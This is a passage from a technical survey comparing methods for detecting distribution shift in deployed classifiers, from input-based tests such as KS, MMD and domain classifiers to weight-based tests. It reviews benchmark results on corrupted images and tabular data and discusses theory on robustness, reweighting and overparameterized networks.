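The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. For every value $z$, it takes the share of source inputs at or below $z$, written $F_S(z)$, and the same share for the target inputs, $F_T(z)$. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$Z = \sup_z\,\lvert F_S(z) - F_T(z)\rvert$$

With 100 source and 100 target inputs, a gap above about 0.19 raises an alarm at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With many features, some gap will exceed 0.19 by chance. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of features. The largest gap must then exceed about 0.27 with 32 features, and about 0.34 with the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

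Testing each feature separately cannot reveal a change in how features combine. Suppose two features are always equal in the source, with both 1 half of the time and both −1 otherwise, and always opposite in the target, with each combination equally frequent. Each feature is still 1 half of the time, so its distribution is the same in the source and the target.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects this change because it compares whole inputs. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, such as $k(x, x') = e^{-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/\sigma}$. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within each sample minus twice the average similarity between samples:

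$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x_S, x_S')] + \mathbb{E}[k(x_T, x_T')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x_S, x_T)]$$

In the example, with $\sigma = 4$, the average similarity is 0.57 within each sample and 0.37 between them, so the squared discrepancy is 0.40. It would be zero if the distributions were the same. To set the threshold, the operator repeatedly shuffles the inputs between the two samples and recalculates the discrepancy. This is slow for large samples because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size.

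An operator can also train a domain classifier, a second classifier that tells source inputs from target inputs. It trains on half of each sample and classifies the other half. Without a shift, it should classify about 50% correctly. With 100 inputs from each distribution, it trains on 100 and classifies the other 100, and a two-sided test raises an alarm if at least 61 are correct. The method is weak on small samples. With ten inputs from each distribution, the classifier trains on only ten and must classify at least nine of the other ten correctly to raise an alarm.

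A domain classifier also estimates the density ratio. If the source and target samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input a 0.8 probability of coming from the target, that input is about four times as likely under the target distribution as under the source.

### Tests on the classifier's outputs

Black-box shift detection tests the deployed classifier's outputs instead of its inputs. One version runs a KS test on the predicted probability of each label, and another compares how often the classifier predicts each label. For CIFAR-10, this reduces the 3,072 values in each image to ten probabilities or one predicted label, so correcting for multiple tests reduces power much less.

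The method comes from work on label shift, where it has a guarantee. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) explains that any label shift changes the distribution of predicted labels if the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of how often it mistakes each label for each of the others) is invertible. The method has no such guarantee for covariate shift.

In the three-value example, the classifier with one weight per value outputs 0.1 for every 0 and 0.5 for every 1 or 2. If the share of 1s falls from 45% to 10% and the share of 2s rises from 10% to 45%, a test on the raw inputs can detect the shift, but a test on the outputs can't, because their distribution doesn't change. Missing this shift is harmless because the classifier's probabilities are right for both values. Missing a shift can be harmful when the model ignores inputs that affect the target. In the simulation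 by Yu and colleagues, the target varied in directions to which the deployed model gave zero weight, so the model's error rose while its outputs stayed the same.

### MAGDiff and the scale from inputs to needed weights

*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) uses values from further inside the network. For one layer, it multiplies the activation $a_i$ of each incoming unit by each of its outgoing weights $W_{ji}$, which gives a matrix of contributions. It averages this matrix over the training examples of each class. For each new input, it then computes the distance between the input's matrix and each class average, which gives one number per class. A KS test compares these distances between source and target.

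Because the weights are the same for every input, the squared distance to class $c$ simplifies to

$$\sum_i (a_i - \bar a_{c,i})^2 \sum_j W_{ji}^2$$

where $\bar a_{c,i}$ is the average activation of unit $i$ for that class. MAGDiff therefore measures how unusual the activations are, and gives more importance to units with large outgoing weights. For example, if a unit's activation is 2 above the class average and its outgoing weights are 3 and 4, it adds 4 × 25 = 100 to the squared distance.

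Rescaling a ReLU unit changes plain distances between weights but leaves each contribution to the next layer unchanged, so it does not affect MAGDiff on the last layer. However, MAGDiff is an input-based test on features that the existing weights define, so a large value does not mean that the classifier needs new weights.

The methods form a scale, from those that ignore the deployed classifier to those that ask how it should change.

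| Method | What it compares | Role of the deployed weights |
|---|---|---|
| KS, MMD or domain classifier on raw inputs | Inputs | None |
| The same tests on a network's last hidden layer | Activations | Fixed, all but the last layer |
| Black-box shift detection | Predicted probabilities or labels | Fixed, all layers |
| MAGDiff | Activations scaled by outgoing weights | Fixed, up to the chosen layer |
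| Detectron | Predictions of copies trained to disagree | Starting point for training |
| Score test or refit on target labels | Deployed and best-fitting weights | The object of the test |

### Detection rates on corrupted images

Rabanser and colleagues ran the most widely used comparison of input-based tests. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Some alterations cause covariate shift, such as noise, adversarial changes, and combinations of rotation, movement and zoom. Removing images of one class causes label shift, and some experiments combined the two. The tests represented each image as raw pixels, the outputs of a trained ResNet18, or a short code from an autoencoder (a network that compresses images). The table gives the share of shifts each method detected at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

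| Target images | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS on predicted probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Counts of predicted labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| MMD on untrained autoencoder codes | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |

The KS test on predicted probabilities did best overall, even though its guarantee is for label shift and most of the alterations were of other kinds. Using only the predicted label loses much of the test's power to detect shift. MMD did worse than the KS test on predicted probabilities, with a detection rate of 35% at 100 images, and worked best on codes from an untrained autoencoder.

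The averages combine very easy and very hard shifts. The best method detected large amounts of noise 63% of the time with 100 images, and the smallest amount only 10% of the time with 10,000. It always detected the shift with 20 images when the target contained only zeros, some of them also rotated and moved. When one digit was partly or wholly removed, it detected the shift 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. The rates for single shifts seem to rest on about 30 trials each, so differences of ten points between them mean little.

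Two further results show that the tests can detect shifts that do not harm the classifier. COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. When the source contained angles from 0 to 175 degrees and the target contained the rest, the tests detected a clear shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also detected a shift between the standard MNIST training and test sets, which should match. The main cause was the sixes, which lean slightly further to the right in the training images, and this difference was also harmless.

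To separate harmful from harmless shifts, Rabanser and colleagues label the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target, then check the deployed classifier's accuracy on them. This requires 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample would. However, these are the most unusual target inputs, so a classifier can fail on them even when its average accuracy hardly changes.

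### How much MAGDiff adds

Arnal and colleagues compared MAGDiff only with the KS test on predicted probabilities, because that test had performed best in the earlier study. They applied noise, blur, and geometric changes at six intensities to a quarter, half, or all of the images from several datasets.

| Average power by number of target images | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
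| MAGDiff | 7.4% | 27.6% | 40.7% | 71.4% | 80.4% |
| KS on predicted probabilities | 4.0% | 15.6% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 59.2% |

Some individual differences were much larger. With 100 MNIST images, half of them strongly blurred, MAGDiff detected the shift 92% of the time and the test on probabilities 5%. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, MAGDiff's average power was 45% with the last layer and 54% with the third-last, against 46% for the baseline. The earlier layer may have done better because its activations retain information about the image that the network later discards. MAGDiff brought no improvement for label shift, where the predicted probabilities already contain most of the relevant information.

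The comparison probably overstates the advantage, because the two tests had the same nominal false-alarm rate but different actual rates. A test with an actual rate of 5% should raise an alarm on about 5% of samples even when the shift is negligible. With 100 MNIST images and the weakest corruptions, the test on probabilities raised an alarm on almost no samples. Its threshold was therefore much stricter than necessary, and a looser one would have detected more of the stronger shifts.

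### Windows of ImageNet images

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) tested larger networks on ImageNet and proposed a detector that uses only the classifier's confidence. Before deployment, the detector sets ten confidence thresholds, each exceeded by a known share of the source inputs. It then measures how far the share of a window of recent inputs above each threshold falls below the source share. If 40% of source inputs exceed a threshold but only 30% of the window does, the shortfall is ten percentage points. The test statistic is the average shortfall over the ten thresholds.

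The detector needs to store only the thresholds and their expected shares. In a simulated timing test with a million source images, it took less than a millisecond per window, while the KS test on probabilities took 95 seconds because it processed the whole source sample each time.

The researchers compared the methods by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a shifted window as more suspicious than an unshifted one. Chance is 50%. The shifts included noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and two collections of unusual photographs.

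| Network and method | 10 images | 50 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, confidence shortfall | 78% | 95% | 100% |
| ResNet50, KS on probabilities | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| ResNet50, MMD on last hidden layer | 75% | 87% | 83% |
| ViT-T, confidence shortfall | 89% | 94% | 99% |
| ViT-T, KS on probabilities | 62% | 82% | 98% |
| ViT-T, MMD on last hidden layer | 61% | 82% | 77% |

The shortfall detector's advantage is clearest for small windows. But it responds only when confidence falls, so it would not raise an alarm if a shift made the network more confident, rightly or wrongly. On ImageNet-O, whose photographs show objects outside the ImageNet classes, its AUROC with ten images was 61%, compared with 96% for MMD on the last hidden layer. Many of these objects probably produced unusual activations in the network without making it much less confident.

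MMD requires so much computation that it was limited to 1,000 source images, while the other methods had 49,000. This may be part of the reason it gained so little from larger windows.

Every corruption for which Bar-Shalom and colleagues list accuracies made the networks less accurate. The loss ranged from 1.4 points for slight noise on ResNet50 to 75 points for heavy noise on ViT-T. The experiments therefore show how well the methods detect harmful covariate shifts, but not how often they raise an alarm on harmless ones.

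### Tabular data and aerial photographs

The best input-based test for images may not be the best for tables. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, compared detectors on 21 tabular datasets with ten types of artificial shift and samples of 10 to 2,000 examples. KS tests on each original column and a domain classifier were among the most accurate methods. The best method overall combined the column tests with the test on predicted probabilities. The column tests detected changes in the inputs, and the test on predictions was better at detecting changes in how common each label was.

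Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also proved that for some label shifts, a test on the classifier's outputs loses power as the classifier becomes less accurate. In their experiments, the test also lost power this way with other kinds of shift. Black-box detection is therefore least reliable for poor classifiers, which may also need monitoring most.

They also explain why the Bonferroni correction can be too strict. With two labels, the predicted probabilities sum to 1, so the KS tests for the two labels always give the same result. The correction still halves the 5% threshold, so the actual false-alarm rate is 2.5%. To fix this, they run the detector on 100 random splits of the source data and use as the threshold the p-value below which 5% of these unshifted results fall.

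*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) shows what happens without such a check. Almansour and Tonguz trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others. The accuracy of a ResNet18 fell from 98% to 84% on one and from 97% to 88% on the other. They ran tests from two software libraries on features from the layer before the output, using windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. On the more harmful shift, the Cramér–von Mises test had a high detection rate even with 16 images. This test adds up squared gaps between cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest gap. A test based on the Hellinger distance needed larger windows.

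The study's measure of success was the share of shifted windows that raised an alarm. A detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%, so the ranking shows which test is better only if all of them have the same false-alarm rate. The timing results are easier to interpret. The KS test ran at different speeds in the two libraries, which matters for a drone that has to do its own monitoring.

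### Four combinations of alarm and silence

An input-based test checks whether the distribution of inputs has changed, while a weight-based test checks whether the classifier needs different weights, so either can raise an alarm without the other. The table gives an example of each combination of outcomes, assuming both tests have enough data and the weight-based test has labels. The first two examples use logistic regression with an intercept and a slope, and the last two use the clinic.

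| Which test raises an alarm | What changes | Best-fitting weights | Error of the deployed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Shares of 0, 1 and 2 go from 45%, 45%, 10% to 10%, 45%, 45% | (−1.74, 1.34) to (−0.87, 0.52) | 32% to 46% |
| Neither | Label probabilities at 0, 1 and 2 go from 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 to 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, with equal shares throughout | (−1.55, 0.93), unchanged | 30% to 37% |
| Input-based only | Share of patients with a fever goes from 26% to 50% | 69% and 3%, unchanged | 10% to 17% |
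| Weight-based only | Influenza among patients with a fever goes from 69% to 30% | 69% and 3% to 30% and 3% | 10% to 20% |

Both tests can detect covariate shift when it affects a misspecified classifier, but the input-based test needs much less data. Suppose the operator suspects that 2s have become more common and raises an alarm when at least five of 20 inputs are 2s. This test needs no labels and has a false-alarm rate of 4% and a power of 98%. The Wald test on the weights needs 100 labelled target examples for a power of about 75%. Unlike the count of 2s, however, it can show that refitting would change the classifier.

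Most of the time, nothing has changed and neither test raises an alarm. But both tests can also miss a concept shift, as the example in the table shows. The probability of a positive label rises by 0.2 when the input is 1 and falls by 0.1 when it is 0 or 2. A straight line through the log-odds cannot fit this bend, and the changes cancel in the equations that determine the intercept and slope, so the same weights remain the best fit even though the error rises by seven points. A more flexible classifier would have needed new weights, so a weight-based test would have detected the shift.

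With 100 patients, an input-based test would almost certainly detect the increase in patients with fevers caused by the clinic's booking line. The best-fitting weights stay the same, so a correctly calibrated weight-based test should raise an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate, even though the classifier's error has risen.

The new virus leaves the share of patients with a fever unchanged, so no test on the inputs can detect it. With labels for 100 patients, about 26 of whom have a fever, a test on the weight for fever would almost always raise an alarm. Score charts and ERICS suit this case, as does counting the classifier's mistakes.

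This last combination cannot occur without target labels, because weight-based methods then have only the unchanged inputs to work with. Under covariate shift proper, it can occur only through a lack of power or a false alarm. If $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, the best-fitting weights can change only if $p(x)$ does, and a sufficiently powerful test on the inputs would detect that change. Such power can be hard to achieve, as in Ben-David's example with the 100th decimal digit.

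### The closest direct comparison

None of these benchmarks includes a detector that measures the change in weights a classifier needs. Ginsberg and colleagues made the closest comparison, testing the Detectron against the Projection Norm and input-based tests, but neither the Detectron nor the Projection Norm measures that change.

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) compares input-based measures with scores from retrained models. One of these scores measures how much worse models trained on each of two labelled datasets do on the other dataset. Like a weight-based detector, this score depends on what the classifier would learn from the new data, but it uses losses rather than distances between weights.

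Oda compared the measures on 202 pairs of datasets, from simulations, electricity prices and forest cover, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with concept shift scores higher than one with covariate shift. The swap scores had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.82. MMD and a related distance between inputs had an AUC of 0 because they always gave the higher value to covariate shift, which is a perfect result for detecting covariate shift.

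The swap scores are below 1 because covariate shift raises them too. In one simulation, the labelling rule stayed the same while the two sets of inputs moved apart, and the score rose from 0.001 to 0.346 because each model was predicting on inputs unlike any in its training data. Weight-based detectors have the same difficulty when the classifier is misspecified or the source lacks the target inputs.

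Oda's alternative trains two domain classifiers on labelled data from both distributions. One predicts the origin $Z$ of an example from its input alone, and the other from the input and the label. The difference between their log losses on held-out examples estimates how much the label reveals about the origin once the input is known:

$$D = \mathrm{CE}(Z \mid X) - \mathrm{CE}(Z \mid X, Y)$$

Here CE is the average log loss. Under pure covariate shift, $D$ would be zero with unlimited data and ideal classifiers. The amount by which the first domain classifier's loss falls below $\ln 2$, the loss from predicting 50/50, also measures the shift in the inputs. For the clinic, the two measures are as follows.

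| | Shift in the inputs | Shift in the labels given the inputs ($D$) |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (booking line) | 0.031 | 0 |
| Label shift (winter) | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Concept shift (new virus) | 0 | 0.021 |

$D$ had an AUC of 1.00 on the 202 pairs. An older nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity did too, but it failed when Oda added many irrelevant features. Computing $D$ requires target labels, and $D$ cannot detect a change in $p(y \mid x)$ at inputs that occur in only one dataset. It also doesn't measure whether the deployed classifier needs new weights. In the first example of the four combinations, $D$ is zero although the best-fitting weights change by 1.20. An operator could therefore use $D$ after a weight-based alarm to find out whether concept shift is part of the cause.

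### A fair protocol

A direct test of weight-based against input-based detectors would have to avoid the problems in these studies. It could proceed as follows.

1. Choose shifts that produce all four combinations of alarms, including covariate shifts that do no harm. Use a large labelled target set, hidden from the detectors, to measure the change in error and to find out whether refitting gives different weights.

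2. Give every method the same number of target inputs and the same source data. Calibrating a weight-based detector with 19 source runs of 100 examples uses 1,900 held-out examples. If a KS test on one feature may compare 100 target inputs with all 1,900 instead of with 100, the gap it needs for an alarm falls from 0.19 to 0.14.

3. Compare only methods with the same access to target labels. Methods without labels, such as the Projection Norm, belong with black-box shift detection and MAGDiff. Score charts and refits belong with error counts and with Oda's measure.

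4. Fix all settings without using the shifts in the test. Then set each threshold on unshifted source samples, and measure the false-alarm rate on further unshifted samples. A threshold from 100 samples, as Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt use, typically gives a rate about two points away from the intended 5%.

5. Score each method separately for detecting any shift and for detecting harmful shift. For the second score, count alarms on harmless shifts as false. A weight-based detector should also get a score for detecting when refitting is necessary. The clinic's booking line, for example, should raise an alarm under the first two scores but not under the third.

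The result of such a comparison can depend on access to labels. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images. At each step, the monitor received one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The classifier's average error passed the tolerated level at about step 600. A monitor that used only the labelled images raised an alarm at about step 800, and one that used only the unlabelled images had raised none by the end.

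The paper's own monitor used both unlabelled images and a few true labels, and raised an alarm at about step 760. A second network labels the unlabelled images, and the true labels correct its bias. For example, if the second network's labels give the deployed classifier an error of 12% on the unlabelled images and 14% on the labelled ones, but the true labels give 17% on the labelled ones, the corrected estimate is 12% + (17% − 14%) = 15%. If this monitor had labels and a KS test had none, comparing the two would mostly measure the value of the labels.

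Distinguishing a power of 70% from one of 80% with reasonable confidence also requires about 150 independent target samples per shift for each method. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used 15 random splits of their data and Rabanser and colleagues used five, so their averages over many shifts are more reliable than their rankings of methods on any single shift.

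## Whether weight-based measures agree with the robustness of neural networks

People usually call a network robust if its accuracy holds up when the data change. Weight-based detectors measure how far the network's weights are from a good fit, and the two measures can disagree. How often they disagree depends on what "robust" means and on how real networks use the weights that their training data leave undetermined.

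### Three meanings of robustness

A network has stable accuracy if it is about as accurate on the target as on the source, and near-best accuracy if no other weights would do much better on the target. It has stable weights if the same weights fit both the source and the target best. When the clinic's booking line raised the error from 10% to 17%, the classifier kept its near-best accuracy and stable weights but not its stable accuracy.

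A fall in accuracy can have several causes, and Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a way to separate them. Their example is a model that predicts employment from census data. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Write $e_S(x)$ and $e_T(x)$ for the classifier's error rate at input $x$ under the source and target labels. Let $C$ be a distribution over inputs that are common in both places, with density proportional to $p_S p_T/(p_S + p_T)$. The rise in error is then

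$$\big(\mathbb{E}_C[e_S] - \mathbb{E}_S[e_S]\big) + \mathbb{E}_C[e_T - e_S] + \big(\mathbb{E}_T[e_T] - \mathbb{E}_C[e_T]\big)$$

The first term is the effect of familiar inputs that are harder than average. The second is the effect of changed labels, which is zero under covariate shift. The third is the effect of inputs that the source rarely or never contained. For the clinic's booking line, the three terms are 2.9, 0 and 3.8 percentage points, and under the new virus they are 0, 10 and 0. Cai and colleagues admit that the border between the first and third terms is partly arbitrary. At the clinic, both terms come from the same feverish patients.

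The calculation needs enough labelled target examples to evaluate a model, but fewer than are needed to train one. It explains a loss of stable accuracy but does not show whether other weights would do better. Refitting would recover none of the clinic's 6.7 points.

### Why flexible networks might need little change

Shimodaira showed that a well-specified classifier keeps its best-fitting weights under covariate shift, and Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be nearly well-specified. If so, covariate shift should hardly change the weights a large network needs. Dockès and colleagues' results on UK Biobank fit this prediction. When the mix of ages changed, reweighting helped a linear model but not a flexible one.

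In that test, however, the source included people of every age that the target did. Networks for images and text are often given inputs unlike any they trained on. They also usually have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the source data perfectly, and training picks one. If the network is well-specified, at least one of these settings also fits the target, but training may not find it. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on which setting training picks, and most of the theory about this comes from models simple enough to solve exactly.

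### Random features and the direction of a shift

In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) studied a two-layer network with random first-layer weights, where training adjusts only the last layer. The inputs are normally distributed, the true output is a linear function of the input plus noise, and only the input covariance changes between source and target. They worked out the exact target error in the limit where the numbers of input dimensions, hidden units and training examples grow together.

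They introduce the idea with ordinary linear regression. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the source inputs in direction $i$, and $r_i$ the variance of the target inputs in the same direction. With $d$ inputs, $n$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected excess error on the target is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n - d - 1}\cdot\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{r_i}{\lambda_i}$$

Suppose there are 99 inputs and 199 examples, so the first fraction equals 1. The source has a variance of 2 in 33 directions and 0.5 in the other 66. The table gives three targets with the same total variance.

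| Target | Variance in the 33 directions | Variance in the 66 directions | Excess error, as a multiple of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as source | 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Evenly spread | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| More concentrated | 2.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The error rises when the data shift towards directions that varied little in the source, because the fit is least precise there, and falls when they shift towards directions that varied a lot. The plain distance between the true and fitted weights is the same in every case, as in the regression example from Ge and colleagues.

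Tripuraneni and colleagues proved that the same ordering of shifts from easier to harder largely carries over to the random-feature network. A harder shift gives a higher error if the overall variance stays the same and the label noise is not too large. They also proved that once the network has more hidden units than training examples, adding more units never raises the target error or widens the gap between source and target error.

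This supports the hypothesis in one respect, since more undetermined weights did not make the network more fragile. That is because training finds the smallest weights that fit, and a larger network spreads the label noise more thinly over its weights. But the result is about errors, so it does not show that the best-fitting weights stay the same.

### When a shift helps or harms interpolating models

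A model interpolates if it fits every training example exactly, including the noise. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, studied linear regression with more inputs than examples, where training picks the smallest weights that interpolate. Let $\theta_S^*$ and $\theta_T^*$ be the true weights for source and target, and $\Sigma_T$ the covariance of the target inputs. They bound the excess target error by a sum of three terms, and the first is

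$$B_1 = (\theta_S^* - \theta_T^*)^\top\,\Sigma_T\,(\theta_S^* - \theta_T^*)$$

The first term, $B_1$, measures how far the best-fitting weights moved. The second comes from the bias toward small weights, and the third from noise in the source labels. Under covariate shift $B_1$ is zero, because the true weights do not change, but the other two terms can still grow. Stable weights therefore do not guarantee near-best accuracy.

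The needed weight change works better here than the movement of the best fit because it is measured from the deployed weights $\hat\theta$ and so includes their errors. In this model the excess target error is exactly $(\hat\theta - \theta_T^*)^\top \Sigma_T (\hat\theta - \theta_T^*)$. With noise of variance 1, this is the square of the Fisher-scaled distance from the deployed weights to the best fit on the target. The Fisher-scaled needed change and near-best accuracy are therefore equivalent measures for linear regression. For networks they agree only approximately, and only when the change is small.

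Mallinar and colleagues also worked out when a shift helps. They divide the inputs into $k$ directions with high variance, which carry most of the signal, and a long tail of directions with low variance. Suppose a shift multiplies the variance of the first group by $\alpha$ and of the tail by $\beta$. Up to constant factors, the part of the error due to label noise changes by

$$(\alpha - 1)\,\frac{k}{n} + (\beta - 1)\,\frac{n}{R}$$

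where $n$ is the number of examples and $R$ is the effective number of tail directions. In one of their simulations $k$ is 10, $n$ is 60, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 0.1. With 150 tail directions, the change is 0.17 − 0.36 = −0.19, so the shift helps. With 1,000, it is 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.11, and the same shift does harm. Extra tail directions protect the model against more variance in the tail, but they don't protect it against more variance in the signal directions.

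The theory predicted how linear interpolators behaved on CIFAR-10. Accuracy improved when the test images were blurred, which reduces their variance, and fell when noise added variance to the tail. Small neural networks followed the same pattern on simulated data when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. When there were more examples than dimensions, networks of every width did worse on both types of shifted data than on the source data. Mallinar and colleagues found the same for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on blurred and noisy images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, and image classifiers usually have more training examples than input dimensions, so the linear theory poorly predicts whether a shift will improve their accuracy.

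Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* how much a linear model's error on the target depends on where the target inputs lie. They allow the target to have any covariance, and prove that an interpolating linear model does about as well on the target as on the source if the target's total variance in the tail directions is no larger than the source's. If the target varies a lot in those directions, the excess error can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Keeping only the source's main directions before fitting gives the faster rate of $1/n$, provided that those directions carry most of the signal.

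In *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024) study a random-feature network with ReLU units and add an independent shift to each input, about as large as the input's own variation. As the sample grows, the excess error on the source goes to zero, but on the target it stays at a constant level. Adding hidden units reduces this level, and so does averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks.

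### Weights that the source data never set

Training gives all these models small weights wherever the data allow a choice. Bayesian neural networks show what happens without this tendency. They use many settings of the weights instead of one, drawn at random in proportion to how well each fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that these networks often do better than ordinary ones on source data but much worse after a shift.

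They explain this with the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are black in every training image, so their value is zero. The first-layer weights for these pixels multiply zero, so they don't affect any training prediction and the data give no information about them. A Bayesian network therefore draws them from the prior, the distribution the developer chose before training, while ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets them to zero. If noise later brightens the corners, the ordinary network multiplies it by zero, but the Bayesian network multiplies it by random weights and passes the result to the next layer. The same happens with any combination of inputs that is constant in the training data, even if no single pixel is.

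A Bayesian ResNet-20 was more than five points more accurate than the ordinary network on clean CIFAR-10 images, but on the most heavily pixelated images it was 44% accurate and the ordinary network was 69% accurate. When Izmailov and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and tested them on photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian versions were nearly 20 points less accurate than the ordinary ones. Misspecification is not the cause, because the ordinary network does better with the same architecture. Izmailov and colleagues partly fixed the problem with a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs do not vary.

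Two networks that fit the source equally well can therefore need very different weight changes on the same target. As with the undetermined weight in the three-value example, the penalty sets the weights on the corner pixels to zero, which is right only if those pixels are irrelevant.

Random weights that harm predictions can still help detect covariate shift. When networks with different sampled weights agree on the source data but disagree on the target data, their disagreements show which predictions the source data do not determine. The Detectron searches for such disagreements by training.

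### Reweighting networks that fit every example

Refitting a classifier to reweighted source data can estimate the needed change in weights without target labels, but it may not move the weights at all in a network that fits every training example. In 2019, Byrd and Lipton found that multiplying some examples' losses by large factors changed a deep network's predictions early in training, but the effect faded as training went on.

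*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated and extended the experiment. Vo trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, weighting one class up to 128 times as much as the other. At first, networks trained with more weight on dogs labelled more images as dogs. After about 230 passes through the data, every network labelled about half of the test images as dogs, and about 30% of images of other objects, regardless of the weighting.

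When a model can fit the training data perfectly, the factors do not affect where the loss is smallest. Suppose a weight $\theta$ should equal 1 for a group of examples, and the training loss is $r(\theta - 1)^2$ for some factor $r$. The minimum is at $\theta = 1$ whether $r$ is 1 or 10. Adding a penalty of $0.1\,\theta^2$ moves the minimum to $r/(r + 0.1)$, which is 0.91 when $r$ is 1 and 0.99 when $r$ is 10. Consistent with this, Vo and the original study both found that a penalty on the squared weights restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

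Two simulated data sets connect this to misspecification. When the classes formed interlocking crescents, logistic regression could not separate them, and its boundary continued to depend on the factors. A small network separated them completely and made the same predictions for every factor. When a straight line could separate the classes, both models converged to the line with the widest margin for every factor. Tang and colleagues cite a more general result that, for linear models with more weights than examples, gradient descent reaches the same solution with or without reweighting.

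The ordinary and reweighted fits of an interpolating network can agree just because both fit the training examples perfectly, even if the target needs very different weights. If a weight-based detector measures no change, that is therefore not evidence that the network is well-specified. An operator can reduce the risk of such misleading agreement by refitting only the last layer, with a penalty, on source examples that the network has not memorised.

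Most of these experiments weighted the loss by class, which is the correction for label shift. Vo also tested covariate shift by merging cats with dogs and cars with trucks, then changing the mix within each pair. The networks classified only about 50.3% of the test images correctly, with or without reweighting. Vo attributes this to the variety within each merged class, but animals and vehicles are usually easy to tell apart. A fault in the set-up seems more likely, so the test shows little about reweighting.

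Later work found ways to give the factors a lasting effect. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, apply the factor to the model's target output instead of to the loss. The target is 1 or −1 for an ordinary example and larger in magnitude, such as 20, for an example from a rare group, so even a perfect fit depends on the factor. In their analysis, larger factors for the rare group reduce the error of the worst-served group but raise the average error. In a simulation with 10 rare examples out of 200, the error of the worst-served group fell until the factor reached 20, the inverse of the rare group's share of the examples. Beyond that point, the majority became the worst-served group.

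The groups in their setting differ in whether a misleading feature agrees with the label. Changing the groups' proportions therefore changes how well that feature predicts the label, so this is not covariate shift. The method shows that reweighting can change a classifier that fits the training data perfectly, but the refitted weights no longer estimate the best fit to the target. A detector that used them would measure the effects of both the chosen factor and the shift.

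### Which benchmarks are covariate shift

Researchers measure robustness on benchmarks, many of which do not match the definition of covariate shift. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that if an input never occurs in the source, its source label probabilities can take any value without affecting the source distribution. Whether $p(y \mid x)$ has changed at that input is then undefined. A benchmark whose source and target inputs do not overlap counts as covariate shift only if one assumes that the same labelling rule applies to both.

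Image corruptions show how much this assumption matters. Suppose the input is a single brightness between 0 and 2, and the label is positive above 1. A filter halves every brightness without changing the labels, so the target inputs lie between 0 and 1 and are positive above 0.5. A brightness of 0.7 is then negative in the source but positive in the target, which is concept shift even though the filter altered only the inputs. This problem hardly arises with photographs, because a heavily blurred dog is unlike any clean photograph of something else. Corruption benchmarks can therefore be treated as covariate shift because their clean and corrupted images barely overlap.

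| Benchmark | What changes | Do target inputs occur in the source? | Is it covariate shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank smokers | Mix of ages | Yes | Approximately |
| Waterbirds, CelebA | How often a misleading feature goes with each label | Yes, but some combinations are rare | Only if the image fully determines the label |
| West Virginia to Maryland | Population of another state | Partly | Probably mixed with concept shift |
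| FMoW | Year and region of satellite images | Partly | Probably mixed with concept shift |
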